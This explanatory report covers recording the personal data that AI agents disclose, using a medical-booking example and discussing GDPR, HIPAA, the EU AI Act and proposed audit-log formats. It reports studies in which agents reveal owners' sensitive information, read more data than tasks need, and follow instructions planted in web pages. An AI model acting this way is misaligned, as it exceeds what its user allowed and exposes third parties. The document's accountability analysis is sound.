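# Disclosure accounting for AI agents that handle personal data

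## What disclosure accounting is, and where an agent's disclosures happen

Disclosure accounting is the practice of recording, each time personal data is shared, what was shared, with whom, when and why, so that the people concerned can find out afterwards. US federal agencies have had to do it since the 1970s, and US hospitals since 2003. The practice now also has to cover AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over several steps by calling tools (programs or outside services such as email, web search or a booking system). An agent that can open its user's mail and files may pass personal data to several companies during one errand, and the user typically sees only the final message.

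Data gets out this way even without an attacker. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined Moltbook, a social network where agents post and their owners can only watch. It found that 34.6 per cent of agents had revealed sensitive personal information about their owners, including details of their jobs, health and finances.

### Where the idea comes from

In 1973 an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed a code of "fair information practice" for computerised files about people. Its report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, recommended that every organisation with such a system keep a "complete and accurate record of every access" and every use, including the identity of everyone given access. Organisations would also tell people, on request, who had used the data about them.

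The Privacy Act of 1974 made a narrower version binding on federal agencies. According to the Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020), an agency must record the date, nature and purpose of each disclosure and the recipient's name and address, keep those records for at least five years, and show them on request to the person the file is about. It does not have to record access by its own officials who need the file for their work. The US health privacy rule gives patients a similar right covering the previous six years. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Accounting of disclosures of protected health information* (2020) requires much the same four items but exempts disclosures for treatment, payment and health care operations, which are a hospital's everyday business.

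Both laws assume an organisation whose staff hand over data in a few known ways. An agent doesn't fit that assumption because it chooses its own steps. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a specification for connecting models to outside services, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model picks the tool and fills in the details of the call. Nobody lists the recipients before the run starts, and the same request made twice may send data to different recipients. The specification tells developers to get the user's explicit consent before any tool runs, but states that the protocol itself cannot enforce this. Even when developers comply, a user who approves the use of a booking tool may not have seen what the agent will enter into it.

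### One step of an agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to book an appointment with a specialist. The agent reads the referral letter and the user's calendar. It sends the clinic's booking tool the user's name, birth date and insurance number, along with their partner's phone number as an emergency contact. It also searches the web for the condition named in the letter and sends a summary of the letter to an agent run by the user's insurer.

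The model itself only produces text, and ordinary software called the harness turns that text into action. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines the harness by four parts: a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what enters and leaves the model's working text; and controls such as limits and checks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also makes the harness responsible for logging every step, so in practice the harness is usually the recorder, the component that writes the record of disclosures. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent. Here that is the user, but elsewhere it may be an employer. The model provider is the company whose servers run the model.

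Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes a single step in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The same sequence applies to an agent booking a doctor's appointment. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model provider. This already crosses a boundary, because whatever the user typed has left the user's machine before the agent has done anything. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as "open the referral letter". The harness carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt to the provider, so the letter has now left the machine too. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message.

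Codex resends the whole history with each request. Anthropic's *Working with messages* describes the same arrangement for its own interface, which keeps no memory between requests. So if the agent makes its five tool calls one at a time, in the order given above, the errand takes six requests to the model. Five of them send the full text of the referral letter to the provider, even though the agent reads it only once.

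A model running on the user's own hardware would remove that crossing. *PrivScope* (2026) describes one arrangement in between, with a trusted program on the user's device. The program stores the user's profile and the results of earlier tasks, and controls what goes from the device to a cloud model. The paper's test case is finding a provider for a medical booking.

The harness can monitor only part of what happens to data on the tool side. Codex can use a web search tool supplied by the model provider's interface, in which case the query may go out from the provider's servers without the harness sending it. External tools connected through the Model Context Protocol run outside Codex's sandbox, the restricted environment where it executes commands, and must enforce their own safeguards. Once the clinic's booking tool has the partner's phone number, the user's harness can't track where the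 number goes next.

The errand comes to six events:

| Event | What happens | Personal data | Who receives it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opens the referral letter | Diagnosis, medical history, the referring doctor's name | The agent | Access |
| 2 | The agent reads the calendar | Appointments, names of other people | The agent | Access |
| 3 | The agent fills in the clinic's booking tool | Name, birth date, insurance number, partner's phone number | The clinic and whoever runs its booking tool | Disclosure |
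| 4 | The agent searches the web for the condition | The condition, which an account or network address may tie to the user | The search company | Disclosure |
| 5 | The agent hands a summary of the letter to the insurer's agent | Diagnosis and history in short form | The insurer | Delegation and disclosure |
| 6 | The harness sends the model everything it reads, at every request | All of the above | The model provider | Disclosure |

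Event 6 happens alongside the other five and is the easiest to forget. The example also leaves out persistent memory, a channel that *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) includes in its survey. An agent with persistent memory might save the diagnosis and bring it up in a later, unrelated task.

### Access, disclosure and delegation

Access means the agent's reading of personal data. It is worth recording, even though reading alone tells outsiders nothing, because the model can put what one tool returns into the next call. *AgentRaft* (2026) describes this chaining of outputs into inputs as both what makes agents useful and how private material reaches people the user never had in mind. When the model runs on someone else's servers, every access leads to event 6 a moment later.

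Agents also read more data than they need. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 invented tasks that could be completed without certain sensitive items, and counted how often the agents retrieved those items anyway. In a typical lapse, an agent requested every field in a patient's file when the task required only two laboratory values. All ten agents over-read, at rates ranging from 7 per cent of cases (a small Llama model) to 52 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4). Agents that completed more tasks tended to over-read more, though GPT-5.1 completed nearly as many as Claude Sonnet 4 and over-read in only 21 per cent of cases. None of the ten models is newer than 2025, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

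Many inappropriate flows of personal data don't show up in the messages an agent finally sends. *AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) checked four boundaries: the user's instruction to the agent, the agent's query to a tool, the tool's response, and the output to a recipient. It tested seven models on 62 tasks for a fictional user called Emma. Final outputs leaked something in 24 to 40 per cent of tasks, but inappropriate flows occurred at one or more of the four boundaries in 82 to 94 per cent. The second range is probably too high, because the researchers wrote Emma's instructions themselves, planted sensitive items where a careless agent would run into them, and used a language model as the judge. For GPT-5, simple keyword matching found inappropriate flows in 53 per cent of tasks, compared with 82 per cent for the language model. Even 53 per cent is well above the highest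 rate found in final outputs alone.

A disclosure is an act that makes personal data available to a party outside the user's own system. The definition in the US health rule, reprinted in the Federal Register (2011), is just as broad and covers the "provision of access" to information as well as its release or transfer. On that reading, sharing a calendar with the clinic is a disclosure even if nobody there opens it. Disclosures can also be hard to recognise. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes three ways they go wrong: the agent sends more detail than the task requires, posts to a wider audience than intended (in the description of a shared calendar entry, for example), or withholds a fact but gives enough context for the recipient to work it out. Event 4 comes close to the third, because the search query contains no name but a search company that knows whose account it came from can still link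 it to the user.

Delegation means handing part of a task, with the data it needs, to another agent. If the second agent runs inside the user's own system, no new outsider learns anything. The insurer's agent is an outsider, so event 5 also counts as a disclosure. This delegation differs from filling in a form because the recipient can act, call its own tools and pass the summary on. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore proposes recording the permissions passed along with the data and the result that came back.

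The partner and the referring doctor are also data subjects in these events, meaning that some of the personal data describes them rather than the user. Neither chose to use an agent or has any reason to suspect that one was involved.

### Chat histories, debugging traces and privacy policies

A disclosure record is an ordered list of entries stating what personal data the agent accessed, disclosed or handed over. People new to the idea tend to assume that some existing document already serves this purpose.

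The chat history, the obvious candidate for a record of disclosures, shows the user what they asked for and what the agent told them, perhaps "You're booked for Tuesday at 10:40". It may omit everything between those two messages. According to Bolin, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

Developers keep a fuller record, a debugging trace, to find out what ran, in what order, and where it failed. OpenTelemetry, an open standard, provides a common format for traces, built from units called spans. Under its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, one span represents one call to a model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommends recording the model's name, the server's address and the amount of text in and out, but makes recording the text itself opt-in. A trace of the booking errand would show six calls to a named model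 and their sizes, but would include the partner's phone number only if the text were recorded. Recording the text would also put another copy of the referral letter in a system that developers browse. TinyFish's newsletter piece *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* notes that the format identifies which software ran but not who authorised it, which an auditor wants to know. Existing tracing systems could still carry audit records. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes sending its own through them, mostly as identifiers, labels and hashes (short fingerprints computed from data), with the full content stored elsewhere.

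A privacy policy differs from a record of disclosures because a company writes the policy before any disclosure happens. A reader can learn from it which categories of data the clinic might share and with what kinds of partner, but not whether the clinic received an insurance number last Tuesday. The 1973 committee asked organisations for both a yearly public notice describing their data and its uses, and a separate record of each access.

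### Three tests for a record

A disclosure record has to cover every disclosure accurately, and someone who can act on it has to read it. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare committee asked for roughly this when it paired a "complete and accurate" record with each person's right to learn what was in it.

The older laws are weakest on coverage. In 2007 a federal court in Kentucky held that the Privacy Act's accounting duty covers only disclosures made under the Act's own provisions, not unauthorised ones, as the Department of Justice notes. Applied to agents, that rule would leave out the entries a user most needs. A record that lists events 3 and 5 but omits 4 and 6 can also mislead, because it looks complete and a reader cannot tell from it that the search company and the model provider are missing.

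An entry can be accurate and still leave out what matters. "Sent contact details to clinic" accurately describes part of event 3 but omits the insurance number. Federal guidance lets an agency skip a running tally if it can reconstruct an accurate accounting when someone asks. That is reasonable for an office that keeps paper files, but an agent's working text does not last in the same way. When the text grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted, so the evidence may be gone by the time someone asks for an accounting.

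Few patients seem to have asked for an accounting. In 2010 the US health department asked hospitals, insurers and others how many patients had ever requested one. Almost 30 organisations reported none since 2003, and more than 90 reported fewer than 20, according to the Federal Register. Many of the respondents opposed any wider duty, so they had reason to stress low demand. Demand may also have been low because the accounting left out what some patients wanted to know. Some withdrew their requests once they learned that it would not show whether a member of staff had been snooping in their file. In 2011 the department proposed giving patients an "access report" naming everyone who had opened their electronic records, but the 2020 edition of the rule contains no such right.

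An agent makes the reading problem worse because one errand can produce hundreds of entries, and few people will read them all. But readers can act on a good record. The Privacy Act requires an agency that corrects a file to inform the earlier recipients for whom it has an accounting, so the accounting also serves as a list of whom to notify. If the referral letter turns out to contain the wrong diagnosis, the user can see from the entry for event 5 that the insurer has the wrong diagnosis too. If someone shows the partner the entry for event 3, the partner can ask the clinic to delete the number.

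## Establishing what must be recorded and who may ask to see it

Several of the main EU and US privacy laws impose duties that an organisation could hardly meet without a running list of everything an AI agent discloses, though none explicitly requires such a list. A private person who runs an agent for their own errands owes almost none of those duties, so these laws leave much of the booking errand uncovered.

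### Duties under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. A company that deploys an agent to arrange staff travel is a controller, and the model provider it hires is usually its processor.

Article 15 lets anyone ask a controller whether it is processing data about them. If it is, they can get a copy of the data and be told the purposes, the recipients "or categories of recipient", the planned storage period, and any available information about where the data came from. The controller normally has a month to reply. Under Article 19, a controller that corrects or erases data must tell every recipient, unless that proves impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the data subject asks, the controller must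 also tell them who those recipients are.

Article 30 requires a record of processing activities, which the controller must show to the national data protection authority on request. The record must list, in general terms, the purposes of processing, the categories of people, data and recipients, any transfers abroad, and, where possible, erasure deadlines and security measures. An entry such as "Contact details, shared with health care providers" would be enough to cover the recipients of a phone number. The need to record individual disclosures comes from Articles 15 and 19. A controller that never noted where its agent sent the number cannot name the recipient or tell it that the number has been deleted.

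### Naming recipients, and the staff who looked

The phrase "recipients or categories of recipient" left room for a vague answer. In January 2019, a man identified in court papers as RW asked Österreichische Post, Austria's postal company, who had received his data. The company replied that it offered data to trading partners for marketing and referred him to a website. After he sued, it added that the recipients included mail-order advertisers, IT companies, mailing-list providers, charities and political parties, but it named none of them. Two Austrian courts accepted this because the wording seemed to let the controller choose between naming recipients and giving only their categories.

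The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, gave the choice to the data subject in *RW v Österreichische Post AG* (2023). The judges found the wording inconclusive and reasoned from the purpose of the right. People need to know who holds their data to check that those recipients were authorised to have it, and to get it corrected or erased. Article 19 already entitles them to the names. A controller must therefore give the actual identity of each recipient, unless it cannot identify them or can show that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

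The court gave the example that a recipient cannot be named if it is not yet known. This is the situation before an agent's run, when nobody can list the services it will call. After the run, an operator could name the recipients if the agent had kept a record. The judgment does not settle whether an operator that kept no record may claim that naming them is impossible, but an earlier case suggests that this claim is weak. In *Rijkeboer* (2009), decided under the GDPR's predecessor, Rotterdam had deleted details of recipients after one year while keeping the underlying data much longer. The court held that this was not a fair balance unless longer storage would have been an excessive burden.

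The CJEU's *Pankki S* (2023) dealt with access inside an organisation. J.M., an employee and customer of a Finnish bank, learned in 2014 that colleagues had opened his customer file several times in late 2013. In May 2018, after the bank had dismissed him, he asked who had looked, when and why. The bank explained that its internal auditors had been checking for a conflict of interest, because someone with J.M.'s surname owed money to a customer he advised. It refused to name the staff. The Finnish regulator backed the bank, reasoning that the log data concerned the employees who had looked, not J.M.

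The court held that J.M. was entitled to the dates and purposes of the look-ups. A date helps a person check whether the processing was lawful at the time. Logs also show how often staff consulted a file, which helps show whether the stated purpose was the real one, and the controller may have to supply a copy of the log information to convey this. Employees who act under the controller's authority and on its instructions are not "recipients", so the data subject can get their names only if these are essential to exercising his rights, and the employees' own rights must be taken into account. J.M. doubted the bank's explanation rather than the staff's authority, and the judges noted that he could raise that doubt with the regulator. Mondaq's *Insight into personal data processing includes log files* describes a more generous national practice, under which a copy of the log generally includes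 the name of the employee who searched.

### Whether an agent is more like an employee or a recipient

Neither ruling involved an AI agent. If a company's agent opens a customer's file, what the customer may learn depends on whether the agent is more like the bank's staff or an outside recipient.

An AI agent closely resembles a member of staff when everything runs on the company's own systems. It acts under the company's authority and on instructions in its prompt. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority, gives the example of a clerk who arranges travel. If an in-house agent replaces the clerk and queries the same services, the guide says, the data processing is the same. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) adds in *Data protection and privacy risks* that agents are not legal entities.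 The GDPR defines a recipient as a person, public authority or other body, and software is none of these. On this view the customer can learn when the agent opened the file and why, but the agent doesn't belong on the list of recipients.

The bank's reason for withholding names would then no longer apply, since an agent has no privacy to protect, and the company could freely state which agent looked. The employee who typed the prompt does have privacy rights and is the closest match to the bank staff in *Pankki S*. In the AEPD's account, one such prompt can set off many operations on personal data, and a data subject with a good reason may ask about it.

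One argument for counting an agent as a recipient is that when its model runs on a provider's servers, every access sends the file to another company. The GDPR counts a company as a recipient "whether a third party or not", so the provider is still a recipient if the controller hires it as a processor. The AEPD likewise tells controllers to inform people when an agent sends their data to another entity's generative AI service. A second argument applies when an agent follows instructions planted in a web page. The court excluded employees from the recipients because they follow the controller's instructions, and such an agent no longer fits that description.

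Both arguments can be right, because one is about software and the other about the company that hosts it. An operator can record the agent's look-ups as it would a clerk's, with a date and purpose for each, and list the model provider by name as a recipient. An agent that strays from its instructions does not become a legal person, but the operator can no longer describe the resulting access as routine staff work, and so has good reason to record it in more detail.

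Each outside company also needs a legal role, because a data subject addresses an Article 15 request to a controller. In the AEPD's scheme, a service that handles personal data only to carry out the operator's task is a processor. When a health facility's agent sends expense data to an insurer, each organisation is a controller in its own right. Roles are harder to assign in long chains, and Lewis Silkin's *ICO tech futures report agentic AI* (2026) lists assigning them among the risks the ICO raised.

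### People who run their own agent

The GDPR does not apply to a "purely personal or household activity", which very probably includes a user letting an agent read their mail and book their specialist's appointment. The partner whose phone number went to the clinic therefore has no Article 15 claim against the user, and the user has no duty to keep a record.

The CJEU refused the exemption to a Swedish parish volunteer who described her colleagues on a public web page (*Lindqvist*, 2003) and to a Czech homeowner whose security camera filmed the street (*Ryneš*, 2014). Users could likewise lose the exemption if their agent posts about their friends on an open network, or if they use the agent for a client's correspondence.

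According to its preamble, the GDPR still applies to companies that supply the means for household processing. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, applied this to smart glasses in an item that Europrivacy reposted. Private use of the glasses may be exempt, but neither their producer nor the provider of a linked app can pass its own obligations to the wearer. By analogy, a company that sells a personal agent is responsible for what it does with the mail passing through its servers.

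It is still much less clear who is legally responsible for the agent's own choices, such as giving the clinic the partner's number. One can argue that the user is responsible, because they set the purpose and the supplier merely carried it out, or that the supplier is, because it designed the system that chose which details to send and the user never saw them. The ICO leans towards giving suppliers the practical responsibility, since members of the public are unlikely to have the skills to govern an agent themselves, but it does not assign legal responsibility for each disclosure. The AEPD guide does not cover domestic use.

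### The US accounting rules

US law requires an entry for each disclosure, but only from certain organisations. The Privacy Act's accounting clause, 5 U.S.C. 552a(c), binds federal agencies, which must keep each entry for five years or the life of the underlying record, whichever is longer. The clause exempts releases under freedom of information law and internal access by the agency's "officers and employees". An AI agent is neither, so the question of how to classify it also arises here.

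The health rule, 45 CFR 164.528, binds health care providers, health plans and the clearinghouses that process billing data. The health department built the rule partly on the Privacy Act, according to its explanation reprinted in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. An accounting may briefly describe the information disclosed and the purpose of the disclosure, and it must include the recipient's address only if known. The organisation has 60 days to respond to a request and may extend that once by 30 days. The first accounting in any twelve months is free.

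The exception for treatment, payment and health care operations exempts most of what a patient would recognise as sharing. For example, a clinic need not list the disclosure when it sends a diagnosis to an insurer to get paid. The rule also exempts disclosures that the patient authorised in writing and those to people involved in the patient's care. The HIPAA Journal's *HIPAA Disclosure Accounting* says it is difficult to know what is left to account for with so many exceptions.

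### The proposed access report

In 2009 Congress tried to close the largest gap. The HITECH Act required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to extend the accounting to disclosures for treatment, payment and operations made through an electronic health record in the preceding three years. It also required HHS to weigh patients' interest in knowing against the administrative burden, as the National Law Review notes.

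In a 2018 request for information, HHS recounted that many hospitals' systems could not distinguish between a staff member opening a file and an outsider receiving it. The access report HHS proposed in 2011 would have covered both, making the distinction unnecessary. According to Hunton's *HHS Pressured to Drop Access Report Provision in Proposed Rule*, the report would also have described what each person did, such as changing or deleting an entry.

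Commenters overwhelmingly opposed the access report. Many wrote that common record systems could not produce it and that upgrades would cost too much. Some added that patients would get nothing usable from it. Industry groups, including the American Hospital Association, wanted the requirement removed or rewritten. The World Privacy Forum supported the report in its *Public Comments* (2011) and urged HHS to let patients benefit from improving technology. A 2013 hearing drew similar complaints about cost and usefulness. In 2018 HHS concluded that the report would burden providers without giving patients meaningful information, and announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal.

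The low demand that hospitals and insurers reported in 2010 seems to have continued. HHS's *Agency Information Collection Request. 60-Day Public Comment Request* (2019) estimated 5,000 accountings a year across about 700,000 organisations, compared with 200,000 requests from patients for access to the health information itself. It estimated that each accounting would take three minutes. These figures are planning estimates for a paperwork notice, not counts of actual requests.

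The cost objection is weaker for agents. A harness already handles most tool calls one by one, so it can record each of those without replacing a hospital's record system. The objection about usefulness still applies because one errand can produce so many entries.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act explicitly requires logging only for "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and help the deployer (the organisation using the system) monitor its operation. Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

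The Act's high-risk category covers uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. A system is not high-risk just because it is an agent. Booking an appointment is not on the list, but the insurer's agent would be covered if the insurer meant it to assess risk or set prices for health insurance. Someone who uses an agent for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer under the Act.

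The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Annex III uses. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. On that timetable, none of the three articles applies in December 2026.

Even once the Act's logging rules apply, a compliant log may be useless to a data subject. Suppose the insurer's agent passes the summary of the referral letter to a reinsurer. An engineer looking for a malfunction may need only the time of the call, the software version and an error code, but the patient needs to know which company received the diagnosis. Article 12 does not require every log to name recipients, describe personal data or be searchable by person. The Act prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must show, among other things, the period of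 use and the database searched.

The Act also does not give the patient a right to read the log. If the log contains data about them, they can request access under Article 15 of the GDPR, as J.M. did with the bank's log, but they will get only what someone chose to record and has not yet deleted. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the EDPB promised to issue joint guidelines with the European Commission in 2026 on how the two laws interact.

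### What regulators said about agents in 2026

European regulators have mostly applied existing duties to agents. The ICO warned in a January report that complex data flows between agents could make it harder to find the information held about one person and to answer an access request. It also suggested that organisations may need a separate system to monitor and interpret an agent's logs.

The AEPD guide followed on 18 February. Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, calls it the first guidance this elaborate from a European data protection authority. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, the AEPD's position is that whatever an agent does remains legally attributable to the organisation that deploys it. The guide comes closest to describing a disclosure record. It recommends logging the information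 that each reasoning process handles, the sources the agent consults and the services it uses, with both inputs and outputs, so that the controller knows which data outside services receive and for what purpose. It also suggests, as an option, giving people real-time information on where their data is going and access to the records of its communication. The logs will contain personal data, sometimes about people unrelated to the task, so they must allow for data subjects' rights, including erasure, which is hard to reconcile with a log designed never to change.

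The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical guidance rather than law. In February its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, and asked for comments on how agents could log their actions verifiably and how to link those actions to a person's authorisation. The paper does not give anyone a right to see the logs.

On 4 December, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead EU regulator for several global technology companies, noted in its *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026) that people who write to an agent's user probably know nothing about the agent or its access to their messages. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages collected through agents, and the regulator obtained commitments that they would not. The statement concerns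 model training and imposes no logging duty, but it exposes a weakness in every right of access, since people cannot ask about an agent they have never heard of.

### Who may ask about the booking errand

The table covers the clinic, the insurer and the model provider as organisations under EU law first and then, where marked, under US federal law.

| Who asks | Whom they ask | What they may learn | Rule |
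|---|---|---|---|
| The user | The clinic or the insurer | Named recipients of their data; dates and purposes of staff look-ups, usually without staff names | GDPR Article 15 |
| The partner | The clinic | That it holds their phone number, any available information on the source, and who else received it | GDPR Article 15 |
| The user, the partner or the referring doctor | The model provider | The same kinds of information, for processing that the provider controls | GDPR Article 15 |
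| Anyone whose data the clinic has corrected or erased | The clinic | Which recipients it had to notify | GDPR Article 19 |
| The data protection authority | Any of these organisations | The general record of processing, and whatever else an investigation needs | GDPR Articles 30 and 58 |
| Authorities enforcing the AI Act | The insurer or its supplier, if the insurer's agent is high-risk | Safety logs, once the duties apply | AI Act Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) |
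| The user | A US clinic or insurer | Six years of disclosures, minus treatment, payment, operations and other exceptions | 45 CFR 164.528 |
| The user | A US federal agency, if it runs the clinic | Date, nature, purpose and recipient of most disclosures outside the agency | 5 U.S.C. 552a(c) |
| The partner | A US clinic | Nothing, because the accounting right belongs to the patient | Outside both US accounting rules |
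| The partner or the referring doctor | The user | Nothing, if the use is purely personal | Outside every rule above |
| The user | Their own agent's harness | Whatever the software happens to keep; nobody has to record all six events in one place | Outside every rule above |

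## Choosing what each entry says

The US accounting laws require the date, nature, purpose and recipient of a disclosure. An agent's entry needs six further items: which agent acted, whom the data describes, where the agent found it, what authorised the act, what the outcome was, and either the content itself or a substitute for it. The last item causes most of the difficulty. Recording the full content makes it possible to answer almost any later question, but it also creates another copy of the insurance number.

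### The ten fields

In event 3 of the booking errand, the agent gives the clinic's booking tool the user's name, birth date and insurance number, and their partner's phone number. Each field of the entry records a detail of that act that someone might later ask about.

The time puts disclosures in order. Without it, a user who withdrew the agent's permission on Wednesday cannot find out whether the clinic got the data before or after then. The agent field should include the agent's identifier, software version and model, because an operator that discovers a fault in one version will want to find everything that version disclosed.

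The data subject isn't always the user. In event 3, one of the four items is about someone else. Designers easily forget to record the data subject because the user seems the obvious answer. If entries don't identify data subjects, the only way to answer the partner's question ("did your agent send anything about me?") is to read every entry in full. Entries also need to give the category of data so that the user can tell what the clinic now holds, and that category has to be more specific than "contact details".

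The source field records where the agent found the data. If the referral letter turns out to be wrong, the operator needs this field to find every disclosure that used the letter, because times and recipients won't identify them.

The recipient has to be someone a person can write to, for example to ask them to delete a phone number. An entry for a call to the "book_appointment" tool should therefore name the clinic instead of the tool and, if a different company runs the tool, that company too.

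Purpose and authority are easy to confuse. The purpose helps a reader judge whether the disclosure was necessary, and the authority shows whether anyone had allowed it. A clinic might have a good use for an emergency contact even though the user never agreed to share one. Authority can come from a click on an approval screen, a standing policy, or permission that another agent passed on. If the entry doesn't record the authority, an auditor can't distinguish an agent that exceeded its instructions from a user who approved something unwise.

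The outcome matters because some of the actions agents request never happen. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, studied 45 sessions of a coding agent on one developer's workstation and found that 40 of 3,548 requested file edits never succeeded. A log of requests alone would have shown all 40 as done. With disclosures, a failed call may still have delivered the data. If the clinic's tool rejects the form because the appointment slot is taken, the clinic may still keep the insurance number. An entry should therefore record separately whether the data was sent and whether the task succeeded.

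Finally, the content lets a reader check the other fields. If an entry gives the category as "phone number" but the agent also sent a diagnosis, a reader could find the mistake only by looking at the content.

### How three designs fill them

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format for agents. The paper is an internet draft, a working document posted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and no standards body has adopted it. Version 01 dates from August 2026 and expires in February 2027. Every record has twelve mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's identifier and version, the type of action and its outcome. A record of a tool call must also include the tool's name and a hash of the parameters the agent filled in. The tool server's address is optional. Sharif forbids raw input or output data anywhere in the log.

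Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, wanted evidence that would hold up in a dispute between organisations. Their record of each action has eight parts:

- intent, the tool call that the model proposed
- policy evaluation, which automatic checks ran and what they decided
- human approval, including who approved and the prompt they saw
- execution, the call that actually ran, with its exact parameters
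- effects, such as the response or an error
- context provenance, the documents and earlier tool outputs that the agent drew on
- code provenance, hashes of the agent's software and tools
- delegation provenance, which agent asked for the action and how much authority it passed on

Recording intent separately from execution is useful for disclosures. If a filter removes the partner's phone number before the call goes out, a reader can see that the agent tried to send the number and that the clinic never got it.

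*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, which was built for agents running on protected hardware. CORDE has the shortest entry. Before any of a user's data leaves, its software files a "declaration" that contains the user's identity, the exact data being sent, the recipient and a stated reason.

| Field | Agent Audit Trail | Agent Flight Recorder | CORDE declaration |
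|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Required | Yes | Absent from the published example; the log numbers each user's declarations in order |
| Agent | Identifier and version required; model optional | Hashes of the agent's software and tools | No field |
| Data subject | No field | No field | The user only |
| Category of data | No field | No field | No field; a reader infers it from the contents |
| Source | No field | Context provenance | No field |
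| Recipient | Tool name required, server address optional; receiving agent required for a delegation | Within the execution part | Required |
| Purpose | No readable field; optional hash of the model's reasoning | No field | Stated reason |
| Authority | Optional: login method, policy reference, human override | Policy evaluation, human approval, delegation | No field |
| Outcome | Required, one of five values | Effects | No field, since the entry comes before the disclosure |
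| Content | Hash only | In full, encrypted and stored apart, with a hash in the record | In full |

None of the three has a field for the person the data is about, which the partner needs. CORDE files everything under the user who supplied it, so the partner's number would appear in the user's declarations, which the partner has no right to open. None of the three has a field for the category of data either.

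Under Sharif's format, a patient could learn from the log that an agent called a tool named "book_appointment" at a certain time and that the call succeeded. They might also learn the server's address. They would see a 64-character hash instead of the data. Similarly, Sharif's worked example logs a £500 payment, and a reader can find the amount but not who received the money.

The patient has two ways around this. Sharif allows operators to keep raw data for debugging in a separate, access-controlled system linked to the log, so the answer may be there. If the clinic hands over its copy of what it received, the operator can also hash that copy and check whether the result matches. An implementer could add a category label to the record, since Sharif asks that software reading the log preserve unfamiliar fields. But the label would be optional, and another company's software would not be able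 to interpret it.

The omission is odd because Sharif requires controllers to work out which records contain personal data, "even in hashed form", so that they can erase it on request, yet the format has no field to help them do this. The format makes more sense for someone like a compliance officer at a payments company, who would find most of what they needed in it. Sharif designed it around the logging article of the EU AI Act and various security standards, and included an optional field for the result of a sanctions check.

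### When the log itself leaks

CORDE's approach of storing everything is the simplest way to answer the patient's question. The first objection to it is the data that builds up in ordinary agent logs.

Khan and Kumar K S searched the 102,233 raw records from their 45 sessions for strings that looked like passwords, access tokens or private keys. They found them in 1,326 records, across 16 sessions. Only 44 of those records were prompts typed by the developer, while 654 were the agent's own messages and 628 were arguments it passed to tools. The 208 matches that the researchers considered most certain came from only five distinct tokens, each of which appeared about forty times on average.

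They then built a second log from the same sessions, filtering the data before it was stored. The filter kept only a few permitted fields for each type of event and dropped messages, commands and tool output. The filtered log contained no credential-like strings. That was almost guaranteed because the filter removed all content, which also meant the log could not show what a clinic had received. The study covered only one developer and one coding product, and it counted credentials, not health or contact details. A personal agent works with personal data, so its log would probably contain more of it than the logs in this study.

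Like OpenTelemetry's format, commercial monitoring tools can record metadata by default and full text if a developer turns it on. According to Sentry's *Data Privacy*, the company removes card numbers and passwords from most of the data it collects, but by default it doesn't remove them from the full text of prompts, tool inputs or tool outputs, which is where Khan and Kumar K S found them.

Courts can also demand a log. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data". The order applied even to chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI would normally have erased within 30 days. OpenAI (2025), in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al*, objected that the order ignored its users' privacy choices. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The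 New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order affected most consumer accounts and customers of the programming interface through which a harness reaches the model. Customers with a "zero data retention" agreement were unaffected because OpenAI had never stored their data. The obligation ended in September 2025, but OpenAI kept some of the data dating from April to September of that year.

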